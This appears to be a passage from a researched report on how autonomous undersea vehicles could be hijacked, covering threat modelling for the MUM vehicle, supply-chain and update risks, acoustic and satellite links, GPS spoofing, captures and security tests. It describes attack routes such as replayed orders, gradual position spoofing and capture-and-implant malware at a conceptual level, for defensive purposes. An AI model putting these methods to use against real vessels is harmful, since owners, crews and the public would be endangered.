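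MUM's modular design matters a great deal for access because it directly connects modules the manufacturer trusts to modules it cannot vouch for. The manufacturer makes the basic modules, including the energy supply and the guidance and control system, which navigates and manoeuvres the vehicle. Customers supply the mission modules, and the manufacturer has no control over how they are made. A ring-shaped network connects all the modules, giving every message a second path if one fails.

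Nies and colleagues worked in five steps. They described the system, profiled likely attackers, listed threats, ranked them and reviewed which components needed most protection. To avoid missing threats they combined several methods, among them STRIDE, a checklist from software engineering that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and the gaining of extra privileges. They considered five types of attacker relevant:

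| Attacker | Skill | Resources | Motive | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental actor | Low | Low | None, only carelessness | None |
| Hacktivist | High | Medium | Political conviction | Disrupting operations, publishing sensitive data |
| Cybercriminal | High | Varied | Money, commercial espionage | Carrying out an assignment |
| Insider | Varied | Varied | Revenge, resentment | Destruction, blackmail, harm to reputation |
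| Competitor | High | High | Corporate interest, industrial espionage | Competitive advantage, harm to reputation |

Insiders and competitors ranked as the most important attackers, followed by cybercriminals and hacktivists. Most of them want to steal an undersea vehicle, copy it, break it or embarrass its owner, and hijacking is one of several ways to do that. A thief, for instance, might redirect the vehicle to a waiting boat.

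The next step produced a large set of threats. The analysis scored each one by the attacker effort required and the resulting damage, then kept the eight highest-priority threats. The last column below applies the four levels of access, which the original analysis does not use.

| Threat | Target | How it could work | Highest access it might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Whole system | The builder unknowingly installs compromised parts or outside software | Write access |
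| Malware | Guidance and control system | Malicious or altered software interferes with navigation | Write access |
| Malware | Command centre | An intruder alters mission plans or navigation | Accepted orders, write access to plans |
| Malicious device | Basic module | Altered firmware, the software built into a device, opens up the internal network | Write access, if other modules trust the network |
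| Malicious device | Payload module | Someone compromises a customer's module before it joins the vehicle | Write access, if other modules trust the network |
| Physical access | Whole system | The buoy or the small remotely operated vehicle serves as a way in | Write access |
| Communication | External links | A nearby attacker uses Wi-Fi, a distant one another external connection | Accepted orders |
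| Electromagnetic attack | External sensors | False or jammed satellite and AIS signals mislead the vehicle | Influence over sensor inputs |

Nies and colleagues conclude that four of the eight routes in the table are the most relevant: attacks on communication, attacks on sensors, malware in the guidance and control system, and malicious devices in basic modules. The table does not list the routes in order of relevance.

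That ranking covers every kind of harm, so it isn't a ranking of ways to hijack MUM. Jamming or deceiving the sensors scores highly but doesn't put the attacker in command. The most important routes for hijacking are malware in the guidance system, malicious devices in basic modules, and attacks on communication that get MUM to accept the attacker's order.

The categories also overlap. "Malware in the guidance and control system" refers to where an attack ends up and "supply chain" to how it gets in, so the same malicious program could count as both. An owner who took the ranking literally might neglect suppliers because they are not in the top four, even though they are one of the more likely routes for malware to reach the guidance system.

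The review then identified five critical components:

- the guidance and control system;
- the command centre;
- external interfaces and communication;
- internal interfaces and communication;
- data management.

Outsiders can attack the first three directly. Internal communication is on the list because a compromised module could use it to spread the attack. Data management is included because someone with physical access could steal mission data or alter the data used to run the vehicle, and those alterations might give them a hidden way into later missions.

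### How someone could change the mission plan

One worked example in the analysis is a threat tree, a diagram that branches from a bad outcome into the ways it could happen. The outcome here is a manipulated mission plan, the simplest form of hijacking.

The tree first divides attacks by when the plan is changed, either before it is loaded into the guidance and control system or during the mission. It then divides attackers into insiders, who already have legitimate access, and unauthorised people, who need physical access to the equipment or virtual access over a network. The last division is by motive. Insiders may be disgruntled or corrupted by someone else, and unauthorised people may have any of the other attackers' motives.

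The tree shows six paths to the same false plan, combining three kinds of access with two times, before launch and during the mission. In the pipeline vehicle's case, a planner at the survey company could move the waypoints the evening before launch, or an outsider could break into the company's network during the mission and send a revised route when the vehicle surfaces. Better passwords might stop the outsider but not the planner. A final check of the plan on the quay might catch the planner's change, but the outsider's route would arrive after that check. Because the tree has no probabilities, it shows which paths exist but not which ones an attacker would take.

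Nies and colleagues chose this example because MUM's operators may need to change the plan mid-mission. New plans are therefore normal, so a false one does not immediately stand out. Experts from other companies may also work in the command centre, where operators change the plans, during the operation.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

The scores rest on the judgement of three experts, who call their assessment subjective and say that the ratings only compare the eight threats with one another. Ritz and colleagues, working in the same project, explain that better numbers are hard to get because vehicles this new have no history of cyber incidents from which to calculate. The threats also remain general because the design was at an early stage. Assessing it that early was partly deliberate, because a team that finds a weakness on paper can still remove it cheaply.

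The five attacker types do not include states, which is a bigger gap, at least for defence readers. Nies and colleagues write that including states would strengthen their conclusion about the top four threats, but they do not show a ranking that includes them. They place MUM in the civilian sector, where the omission is easier to defend. Furgolle, however, lists MUM among military projects, and a navy would have to put foreign states first on its list of attackers.

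The demonstrator does not seem to have sailed. Fraunhofer FKIE, the institute responsible for MUM's cyber security, expected tests by early 2025 (*Collaborative research project receives funding for new modular underwater vehicle*). The vehicle was still in production that October, according to *Bridging XLUUV and MASS* (Rethfeld, Klein and colleagues, 2025). In May 2026 the shipbuilder TKMS (2026), which coordinates the project, announced that the classification society DNV had approved the design in principle. TKMS expected the 25-metre vehicle to sail for the first time in 2026 and scheduled a demonstration test for late in the year. No public report of either seems to have appeared by early December.

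There also appear to be no published security tests of the vehicle. DNV gave its approval after reviewing design documents, and TKMS mentions no attempt to break in. Wolsing, Saillard and colleagues had already built a virtual testbed for finding vulnerabilities in such vehicles (*XLab-UUV*, 2023), and Ritz and colleagues planned to try their defences first in testbeds and then on the demonstrator. The ranking is a well-informed opinion until test results appear.

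### Suppliers

All the routes below are available to an attacker before launch, while the vehicle is in a factory, workshop or harbour. Radio and acoustic links, and capture at sea, become relevant after launch.

A supply-chain attack can begin before the owner receives the vehicle, and it can come through a supplier's own suppliers. In a European Security & Defence article by Alix Valenti, Alain Deturche of the French defence company Thales said that large contractors have spent years securing their own production, which leaves subcontractors as the easiest target. The attacker hides malicious code in what the subcontractor delivers, and the code stays inactive until it receives a particular command. Axel Durbec of Exail, whose products include uncrewed surface craft, reported cases in which attackers had tampered with systems at the production site so they could access them remotely once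 a navy was using them.

Those cases would be close parallels, but the article gives no names, dates or outcomes, and both men work for companies that sell secure systems. The method also suits ships better than AUVs, because code that waits for a remote command is less useful in a vehicle that is out of contact for most of its mission.

Compromising one part does not necessarily give an attacker control of the vehicle. Altered sonar firmware could send false echoes to the decision software, but this would only influence its sensor inputs. The attacker could use the sonar to hijack the vehicle if its connection also let them change the guidance system.

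Compromising a supplier appeals to an attacker because it can affect many vessels at once. *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), a study of how mariners see cybersecurity, cites a ransomware attack on maritime software that affected 1,000 ships. Ransomware locks up data until the victim pays, so this was disruption rather than hijacking, but it shows how many vessels can depend on one supplier (a large *n* in the model).

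Here the owner must protect knowledge of where all the hardware and software came from. Mark Keyworth of the consultancy BMT wants buyers to trace equipment back to the motherboard and the chip, and Patrick Radja of Naval Group, a French shipbuilder, wants outside software to be just as traceable. Few buyers of a small survey vehicle could trace its parts and software that far.

### Software updates

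Every update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the software through the supply chain, and the owner installs it willingly. The best-known case involved ordinary office networks. In 2020 investigators found that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, which shows who released a file but not whether someone tampered with it before signing.

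The hackers later exploited only a small fraction of those customers. An attacker who compromised a vehicle maker's software updates would likewise have to choose between using the access widely and keeping it secret.

Refusing updates would leave known flaws open. Deturche says that each system on a naval platform has its own update cycle, which makes it hard to keep an accurate list of weaknesses, and that safety certification hinders easy, regular patching. He was discussing surface craft, but an AUV has the further problem that it may be under water when a patch comes out. The owner has to protect the computers used to build the software, the keys used to sign it and the path by which it reaches the vehicle, and keep a reliable record of which version each vehicle is running.

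### Maintenance

During maintenance, people and computers have access to the vehicle when its casing may be open and nobody is watching its behaviour. Nies and colleagues note that MUM's modular design makes physical access easier, and that an attacker might not need the vehicle itself, because the buoy or the small remotely operated craft could provide a way in. These accessories may spend time in workshops with much lighter security.

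Ritz and colleagues advise against relying only on a submerged vehicle's isolation to protect it. They call such a vehicle "water"-gapped, after the air gap that separates a sensitive computer from all outside networks. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an air gap that failed. It reached isolated control computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely on removable drives, and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

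An AUV is isolated during a dive, but staff connect it to other computers before and after to load plans and download data. An attacker could use those connections to reach it, much as Stuxnet reached an isolated plant. However, Stuxnet took great effort and detailed knowledge of that plant, which few attackers could match. Owners need to control the laptops and storage drives used for servicing, know who has connected what, and compare the vehicle's software with a trusted copy before the next launch.

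### Third-party payload modules

A payload module may be a scientific instrument, a camera system or a package of tools, and it may come from a company that the vehicle's builder has never dealt with. Nies and colleagues warn that such modules may be "black boxes" that the operator cannot inspect, and that they may contain a hidden way in.

Suppose the pipeline company rents a chemical sensor to look for gas leaks. The sensor has to connect to the vehicle to get its position, so that it can record where it found a leak. If that connection only delivers the position, a compromised sensor can do little more than report false gas readings. But if it leads to a network on which the guidance system accepts messages from any module, the sensor may be able to change the vehicle's route.

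*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010) showed that an attacker who controlled almost any one electronic unit in a car could interfere with many others, including the brakes. The researchers did this by connecting a computer to the car's internal network, whose designers had assumed that everything on it belonged there. A vehicle that accepts modules from many customers cannot safely assume this, though whether any particular AUV makes that assumption depends on its design. The owner needs to protect the boundary between payload and guidance, and also the module itself on its way from the customer's workshop to the hull.

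### The command centre

An intruder in the command centre may not need access to the vehicle itself, because a vehicle that checks only whether an order came from the centre will obey the intruder's orders. One centre may also direct many vehicles, and the staff who should notice a problem may be looking at screens that the intruder controls.

In 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews fly Predator and Reaper drones. The Air Force said it discovered the malware on portable drives approved for moving information between systems. The malware was designed to steal login details, and according to the Air Force it never threatened control of the aircraft, because the infected network was separate from the flight controls.

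States are interested in shore facilities. European Security & Defence reports that in May 2023 Microsoft detected Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against critical infrastructure on Guam, a hub for American forces in the Pacific. In the magazine's view, the hackers could have gone on to modify tools and commands if nobody had noticed them, though this judgement does not concern undersea vehicles.

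Owners have to protect the consoles, the stored plans and the keys that authenticate commands. Restricting entry is not enough, because some people who need access, such as MUM's outside experts, do not work for the owner.

### Insiders

Insiders can use every route described so far with less effort than anyone else, because they know the procedures, have the passwords, and can be near the vehicle without surprising anyone. Nies and colleagues assign them, along with competitors, to the strictest of the four protection levels in the industrial security standard IEC 62443.

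In a well-documented case from 2000, Vitek Boden used a laptop and radio equipment to send commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the system's radio controls, and had then failed to get a job with the local council. He had left the contractor by the time of the attack, so he knew the system but no longer had an insider's access to it. The case counts as a hijacking in the sense used here, though of pumps rather than a vehicle, because the equipment accepted his commands.

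Most insiders who let an attacker in probably do not mean to. The portable drives at Creech were approved, and the MUM analysis includes accidental actors for this reason. Almost any break-in involves somebody's mistake, so the figure European Security & Defence cites from unnamed reports, that human error is to blame for 90 per cent of successful attacks, is too vague to use. The owner can protect the process by making sure that no one person can change a mission plan, approve it and delete the record of the change.

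### Comparing the routes

Attackers can choose their route, so closing one helps less than it may appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.02 chance of success through the command centre and a 0.015 chance through software updates with the same resources. Perfectly protecting the command centre would lower *p* only to 0.015, because the attacker would switch to updates.

For hijacking, the command centre and software updates are probably the most important routes. Both give direct access to orders, plans or software, and both can affect many vehicles at once. Maintenance and payload modules usually expose one vehicle at a time, and a payload module is dangerous mainly where the internal network trusts connected devices too readily. No incident data exist to confirm this ranking, and it varies by vehicle. A glider follows a simple plan and carries few outside modules,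 so the command centre is the main concern. The payload is a much greater risk for an extra-large vehicle that carries a different customer's equipment on every voyage.

Which routes matter most also depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants money this year has little use for a flaw hidden in a component that will not go to sea until 2030. A state may be willing to wait, so a navy should worry about its suppliers more than the MUM ranking suggests.

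## Can an attacker gain control after launch?

After launch, an attacker can reach an AUV by sending signals to its receivers or by capturing it. False signals can send the vehicle off course, but its software will not accept them as orders if it checks who sent them. Capture offers much more control because the attacker may gain write access to the software. The attacker must then return the vehicle to service without making its owner suspicious.

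### What the vehicle exposes at the surface

An AUV that surfaces to report may use satellite navigation, satellite communication, mobile phone networks and, close to a ship, Wi-Fi, all within a few minutes. A vehicle that stays submerged can communicate through a relay. *Cryptography-Based Secure Underwater Acoustic Communication for UUVs* (2025), a Chinese review of the field, describes a typical chain in which underwater devices send acoustic messages to a buoy or an uncrewed boat, which passes them to a control centre by radio or satellite. Commands travel back along the same chain, and an attacker can try to enter it at any point.

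| Link | When the vehicle can receive | Where the attacker has to be | What a false signal could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi or local radio | At the surface | Nearby | Deliver an order, if the vehicle accepts it |
| Satellite communication | At the surface | Usually inside the command centre or the satellite company's network | Deliver an order, if the vehicle accepts it |
| Satellite navigation | At the surface | Within radio range of the antenna | Shift the vehicle's estimate of its position |
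| Acoustic modem | Whenever the modem is listening, at any depth | In the water, within acoustic range | Deliver an order or false data, if the vehicle accepts it |
| Buoy or other gateway | While the vehicle is in contact with the gateway | Near the gateway, or in the network behind it | Pass on an order that the vehicle accepts because it came through the gateway |

Most of these links are closed most of the time. If a vehicle surfaces for ten minutes every twelve hours, its radio links are open about 1.4 per cent of the time. Over a 30-day mission, that is ten hours spread across 60 surfacings.

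An attacker who checks at a random moment has a 1.4 per cent chance of finding the vehicle at the surface. Waiting in the right place for three hours raises the chance of catching at least part of a surfacing to 26 per cent (190/720, because the ten-minute surfacing may begin before the attacker arrives), and waiting twelve hours makes it certain.

Finding the right place is harder. At 5 knots, the vehicle can travel 111 km between surfacings. An attacker who saw it dive but does not know its plan would have to search a circle of nearly 39,000 square kilometres, almost the size of Switzerland. An attacker who had stolen the mission plan would not need to search.

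The calculation applies only to attackers who have to be near the vehicle. An intruder in the command centre can queue a false order for the vehicle to collect the next time it surfaces. A buoy may float in plain view all day, which gives an attacker who wants to reach the vehicle through it far more than ten minutes.

The six-hourly position check that would shorten an attacker's control in the earlier example also raises the exposure from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent, because the vehicle surfaces more often. Experts consulted for RMIT University's *Australia's Trade and the Threat of Autonomous Uncrewed Underwater Vehicles*, a study funded by Australia's defence department, warned that surfacing to use the radio could be fatal to both vehicle and mission where secrecy is essential. For a pipeline survey, which doesn't need secrecy, the extra checks are probably worthwhile.

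### Why reaching a receiver is not enough

A false order takes effect only if the radio or modem decodes it, the software accepts it as new and as coming from the command centre, and the vehicle's limits allow the action it specifies.

Decoding acoustic messages is the attacker's smallest obstacle. NATO has adopted JANUS, an open standard for these messages, so that modems from different makers can work together. Anyone can read the standard and write a correctly formatted message, but it is no use to an attacker who can't authenticate it.

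The vehicle usually checks who sent an order by using an authentication code. The command centre and the vehicle share a secret key. The centre uses the key to calculate a short code from the text of the order and sends the two together. The vehicle's software repeats the calculation and discards the order if the codes differ. An attacker who transmits without the key can at most jam the centre's signals.

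A code alone does not prevent a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine order and sends it again later. A thief, for example, could benefit from replaying an old order to surface. In a University of Padua thesis, Signori studied replay and jamming as attacks that need little knowledge of how an underwater network operates. Numbering or dating every order prevents replay by letting the software accept each one only once.

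These checks protect the link but not the command centre, where an intruder can use the real key. No public survey seems to show how many vehicles in service make all the checks, so nobody outside the industry can quantify the chance that a forged order would work.

### Orders sent through the water

A submerged vehicle loses its radio links but can still receive acoustic messages, and a message it accepts can change its depth. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial off La Spezia, Italy, on 19 November 2025, in which two AUVs, a leader and a follower, dived to random depths and exchanged messages. An operator then sent a trigger message from a buoy's modem. This started a procedure that matched the vehicles' depths to conditions in the water, so that the researchers could compare communication before and after.

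This trial involved no attack, but it shows that one short message can change where submerged vehicles go, even over a link far too slow for steering. The message only selected a procedure that engineers had already installed, so someone who forged it could have chosen among the installed procedures but could not have added a new one.

Sound spreads in all directions, so an attacker can listen to an acoustic link and transmit on it, possibly from far away. The Chinese review mentions a university team that achieved a 110 km acoustic link in offshore trials, though the amount of data sound can carry falls steeply with distance.

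Authentication burdens communication more under water than in air. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) says that cryptographic protocols reduce a data rate that is already low. If an order is 64 bits long and the link carries 100 bits a second, adding a 128-bit code triples the sending time from 0.64 to 1.92 seconds. The longer message is also more likely to contain errors. The Chinese review puts the error rate of acoustic channels at up to one bit in 1,000. At that rate and without error correction, the bare order would arrive intact 94 per cent of the time (0.999⁶⁴) and the longer message only 83 per cent (0.999¹⁹²).

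Shortening the authentication code would be a better way to reduce the delay on this slow link than leaving the code out. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and each guess over the link would take 0.96 seconds, so an attacker would need about 65 years on average to find the right one. Some protection is evidently practical on small vehicles, since the Chinese review describes a vehicle of about 50 kg that used encryption and authentication over 50 km and needed 40 per cent less energy than conventional methods.

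Another approach is to examine the echoes and distortions a signal picks up in the water, which depend on where the sender is. *Location-based Physical Layer Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Communication Networks* (2023) uses the sender's position to authenticate messages. If a message is supposedly from the support ship but arrives from somewhere else, it is probably false. This check adds almost nothing to the length of the message.

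*Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (2018) used a computer model of sound in the sea to examine how an attacker might defeat a check on where a signal came from when several trusted devices listen together. The simplest attacker transmits under a false name, which can work near the real sender. A more capable one shapes the transmission so that it reaches one listener as if it had come from the right place. Doing this for more listeners at once, up to all of them, is "orders of magnitude less realistic".

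Location checks are a useful addition to a secret key where many devices work together. They are a poor replacement for a key on a long solo patrol, because an AUV 500 km from home has no trusted neighbours to consult and its support ship may have moved since they last made contact.

False information can also do damage without giving an attacker control. *Location Spoofing Attacks and Defense Strategies* simulated underwater networks in which devices use their neighbours' positions to choose where to send data next. When an attacker reported false positions, far less data got through. The owner of such a network might lose contact with a vehicle, but the vehicle would still follow its own plan.

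If an attacker does get a message accepted, the owner may be slow to react. *Review on Semantic Modeling and Simulation of Cybersecurity and Interoperability* (Kotis, Stavrinos and Kalloniatis, 2022) notes that low data rates under water make it slower to assess an alarm and respond, which gives intruders longer to work unnoticed. In the model of the attacker's gain, the acoustic link has a low *p* and a high *t*.

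### Steering a vehicle with false positions

An attacker can divert a vehicle without getting it to accept a command, because the software needs the vehicle's position to steer. Civil satellite navigation signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, so a receiver can mistake a stronger counterfeit signal for a real one.

Suppose an AUV surfaces and receives a false fix that places it 2 km east of its true position. Its next waypoint is 20 km to the north. The software steers slightly west to correct an error that does not exist, and the vehicle ends up 2 km west of the waypoint. In general, if the waypoint is at *W* and the false fix adds a displacement *d*, the vehicle goes to *W* − *d*.

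The vehicle's own position estimate limits how far a false fix can mislead it. If that estimate typically drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled (a figure invented for illustration), the error after 111 km under water would be about 1.1 km. Software that compares the estimate with the fix could accept a false fix within that range as ordinary drift and reject one that is 20 km out. To push the vehicle further off course, the attacker would have to be present each time it surfaced, because a single genuine fix would correct the error and might expose the deception.

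Bhatti and Humphreys describe the best-known demonstration in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. It took place in June 2013 aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht whose captain had agreed to take part. According to UT Austin, the researchers' university, the yacht was about 30 miles off the Italian coast on its way from Monaco to Rhodes. The researchers broadcast counterfeit signals from the upper deck towards the ship's antennas, and no alarm went off on the bridge.

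The researchers first made the yacht appear to drift sideways, slowly enough for an ocean current to explain it. The crew corrected for this false drift to stay within 200 metres of the planned line, which took the yacht off that line. Once the yacht was 200 metres away, the researchers increased the false drift. They stopped it at 700 metres, leaving the yacht on a course parallel to the planned one. Humphreys recalled that everyone could feel the ship turn, but that "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line".

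Afterwards, Bhatti and Humphreys tested whether software could have caught the deception by comparing GPS with the ship's compass and speed. Their detector missed the slow first stage. It caught the faster second stage in time in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks began. They also calculated how often the most damaging attack would take a ship past a safety limit before the detector noticed, even with the best possible interval between checks:

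- With a limit of 200 metres, as in the experiment, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.
- With a limit of 3 km, it would succeed about 67 per cent of the time.
- With a limit of 7 km or more, it would almost never succeed.

Subtle deception is thus most dangerous where there is little room for error, such as during a harbour approach or a survey that must stay above a pipe, and it matters less on an ocean crossing.

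The conditions favoured the attackers. They were aboard the yacht with the captain's permission, a few metres from its antennas. The yacht's speed log was out of order, so the detector had to assume a constant speed. Military GPS signals are also much harder to counterfeit, because outsiders cannot predict them.

An AUV that surfaces for ten minutes is open to false fixes only for those ten minutes, whereas the researchers could influence the yacht continuously. But an AUV has nobody on board to feel it turn. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, observes that experienced sailors can often work out why a sensor is behaving oddly and that uncrewed vehicles are less able to do so. Crews can still miss navigation faults. In 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and the navigation system switched to estimating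 the position from compass and speed. The crew did not notice until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 km off course.

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their article, they knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind. That has since changed. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed the positions that more than 367,000 vessels reported by AIS between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The researchers looked for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots or journeys across land, and then for places where many ships showed them at the same time. They found 31 of these hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of GPS spoofing.

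One such area was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and remained stuck for more than five weeks. The same false pattern had appeared there in January. Another was the Strait of Hormuz, where spoofing occurred more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran. An AUV that surfaced in such an area could receive a false position even if nobody knew it was there.

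These findings do not show that anyone is steering particular ships. Regional spoofing shifts the apparent positions of many vessels at once, often by kilometres, and a vehicle that compares the false position with its own estimate has a fair chance of rejecting it. The method flags only deviations of more than 5 km from a ship's predicted path, so it would miss an attack like the one on the yacht, which moved a single ship by 700 metres. The number of subtle attacks could therefore be zero or quite large.

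Some AUVs work out their position from acoustic beacons, so a false beacon could mislead them even underwater, much as a false satellite signal would at the surface. The attacker would need equipment in the water within range of the vehicle, and there seems to be no public record of anyone doing this to a working vehicle outside a test.

A false position can also lead to physical theft. Strachan's *Deep Data* (Marine Technology Magazine, 2023) gives two dangers of feeding false positions to surfaced AUVs, a failed mission and capture of the vehicle. An attacker who cannot get the vehicle to accept an order might still get it to surface near the wrong boat.

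### Documented captures

China's seizure of an American glider in 2016 is the best-documented case. On 15 December the survey ship USNS Bowditch was recovering two gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat, which picked up one of the gliders before the Bowditch could (Cronk, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). The Chinese ship had come within 500 yards of the Bowditch (Stars and Stripes, *China returns underwater drone seized in South China Sea*). The destroyer USS Mustin took the glider back near the same place on 19 December (DoD News, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return*, 2016).

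The Chinese crew did not need to defeat any software to take the glider, which had just finished a pre-programmed survey and was waiting for collection beside a large, conspicuous ship. The glider was also of modest value. The Pentagon's first statement, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (Small Wars Journal, 2016), described it as an unclassified system that gathered data such as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound.

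In January 2018, the Houthi movement in Yemen released a video of a torpedo-shaped undersea vehicle, apparently an American-made survey model, that it said its naval forces had captured. The Houthis put the vehicle on display and are not known to have sent it back to sea.

Fishermen made several later finds. In January 2021, the Indonesian navy displayed the glider that fishermen had caught in their nets and took it for study. At the end of 2024, Philippine fishermen found another vehicle, which police suspected was Chinese, off the province of Masbate. These finds show how easily people can obtain a vehicle without looking for one, since a glider drifting at the surface with a flat battery cannot get away from a fishing boat.

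There is no public evidence of tampering in any of these cases. The American glider is the only vehicle known to have been returned to its owner. China's defence ministry said its sailors had examined the object and then identified it as American. China held it for four days, which would have been long enough to copy stored data and perhaps to alter something. There seems to be no public account of what American technicians found when they inspected the glider, or of whether it went to sea again. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a navy that found malware in a returned vehicle would have good reasons to keep quiet.

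### Capture, alteration and release

RMIT's researchers consulted more than 50 people from government, the navy, industry and universities, and held workshops in Melbourne, Canberra and Darwin in 2023. One expert described a scenario in which someone captures an undersea vehicle, implants malware in it and returns it to the sea. Participants considered this a real threat, particularly because captures had already happened.

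An RMIT University study lists four things an opposing state could do with a captured Australian vehicle: learn from its technology, make it work less well, contaminate the data it collects, or modify it so that it still looks Australian but is "owned" by the opponent. Only the last is a full hijacking. The study also raises the question of whether Australia could tell that one of its vehicles had been "turned" and distinguish it from its own or allied craft.

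The warning matters because a navy recognises its own vehicles largely by their appearance, sound and identification signals, and a hijacked vehicle would still match on all three. It could enter a harbour that a foreign craft could not approach, and anyone who traced an incident back to it would find Australian equipment.

The scenario is also hard to carry out. The attacker has to take the vehicle without the owner noticing, make a change that works, return the vehicle to a plausible location, and hope that the owner does not reinstall the software before the next mission. If each step had an even chance of success, the plan would succeed one time in 16. The last step matters only if the attacker also wants to control later missions.

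A captor has to find the vehicle, open it, alter it and release it before the owner notices a missed report, which leaves less than twelve hours if the vehicle surfaces to report every twelve hours. A simple change to the mission plan might fit into that time if the captor had prepared it on an identical vehicle. Working out unfamiliar software would take far longer. A captor would have more time with a glider that reports only when it has something to send, or that often goes silent for technical reasons.

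An attacker who returns a vehicle openly avoids the deadline, but the owner then knows it was taken. After the 2016 seizure, the US Navy knew who had held its glider and for how long, so it had good reason to distrust it. An owner has more trouble judging a vehicle that comes back through a third party. If a fishing crew hands in a lost AUV after three weeks, the owner cannot easily establish where it was in the meantime, and a company pleased to recover an expensive machine may not ask. Tamper protection and ways to erase a lost vehicle's memory can reduce the danger. RMIT also makes the simpler recommendation not to risk new or classified technology on missions that do not need it.

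### The ship that takes the vehicle back

An altered vehicle can do harm even if it never carries out a false order at sea. When the crew lifts it on board after a mission and connects it to a computer, any malware on it has a connection to the ship.

Marine Technology Magazine says malware could take this route into crewed submarines, crossing from an infected vehicle while the crew connects it to shipboard systems. The US Navy has known about the general problem since at least 2014, when Vice Admiral William Hilarides, who then led the command that builds and maintains its ships, said networks outside the hull pose a serious risk to submarines, given their nuclear reactors and weapons.

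How far the malware would spread depends on which systems the recovery computer can reach. If that computer only stores sonar files, an infection might damage only those files. Wright warns that faulty information from one sensor can spread through all connected systems, and that built-in tests often miss a sensor that works badly but has not failed. Malware can also lie dormant until triggered by a certain date, position or machinery state. It would not need a message from the attacker, so it could act even while a vehicle or submarine is isolated at sea.

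The most useful computer for an attacker may be the one on the ship that loads mission plans onto the vehicles. If a survey ship prepares ten AUVs on the same console, malware from one captured vehicle could reach the other nine. In the model, this raises *n* from one to ten, even though the attacker has captured only one vehicle. The attack would take considerable skill, because malware that runs on the vehicle's computer will not necessarily run on the ship's. There seems to be no public case of malware spreading this way from an undersea vehicle.

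Experts at RMIT's workshops also saw little value, for the time being, in attackers using their own undersea vehicles to carry out cyberattacks on ships and ports, at least without help from other craft. Small vehicles have little battery power to spare, and without a physical connection they need a slow radio link at the surface, which may reveal them. Aerial drones and uncrewed boats would do the job more cheaply.

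Those doubts do not apply to a captured vehicle that returns to its owner. The crew brings it aboard and plugs it in, so it does not have to approach a ship unseen or break into a network by radio. The crew should inspect it on a computer isolated from the rest of the ship before connecting it to the ship's systems.

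## Has an undersea vehicle been hijacked, and what have security tests shown?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a software hijacking of an undersea vehicle. Reports describe captures, losses and suspected intrusions, but in none of them did an owner, investigator or attacker show that a vehicle had followed someone else's software, mission plan or orders. The best evidence about how hard a hijacking would be comes from security tests, most of which took place on land, in the air or on a computer.

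### The closest cases

On 8 September 2026, Iran said it had captured an American uncrewed submarine in the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon replied that the vehicle had malfunctioned more than a day earlier (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*). The US Navy called the Anduril-made vehicle defective and unclassified (Tom's Hardware, *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*).

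Picking up a broken vehicle is theft rather than hijacking. But a vehicle with altered software could also look broken to its owner, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a vehicle broke down or was hijacked. A similar dispute over an American drone has lasted 15 years. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 stealth drone and said its forces had brought it down electronically. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled the question.

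The closest maritime case is the supertanker VL Prosperity. gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026) reports that American officials told Bloomberg investigators had found evidence of hackers in the ship's propulsion system. The officials did not know how long the hackers had access or what they could have controlled. They placed the breach near the Texas coast, whereas Cluley places the interference with the engine near Gibraltar. The FBI said there were "no reports of operational disruptions". Hackers therefore likely accessed the propulsion system, but it remains unproven that they controlled the ship.

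A ship also has better ways to recover than an AUV. Svante Einarsson of DNV told Bloomberg that most vessels have backup systems that let the crew continue operating. An AUV may carry backups too, but it has no crew to decide when to use them.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Navies have reasons to hide a successful attack, and so do attackers, because an owner who learns of a method can block it. Owners may also never find out about an attack, because when an AUV fails to return, the evidence usually stays on the seabed with it. Britain's Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, and investigators had to work out the likely cause without the vehicle. Nobody suspected an attack, but investigators of a hijacking could face the same difficulty.

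The lack of publicly confirmed hijackings is stronger evidence that none has occurred if hijackings usually become public. If attackers had hijacked five vehicles and each case had a 10 per cent chance of public confirmation, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none had been confirmed. With a 50 per cent chance of confirmation per case, that figure would fall to 3 per cent.

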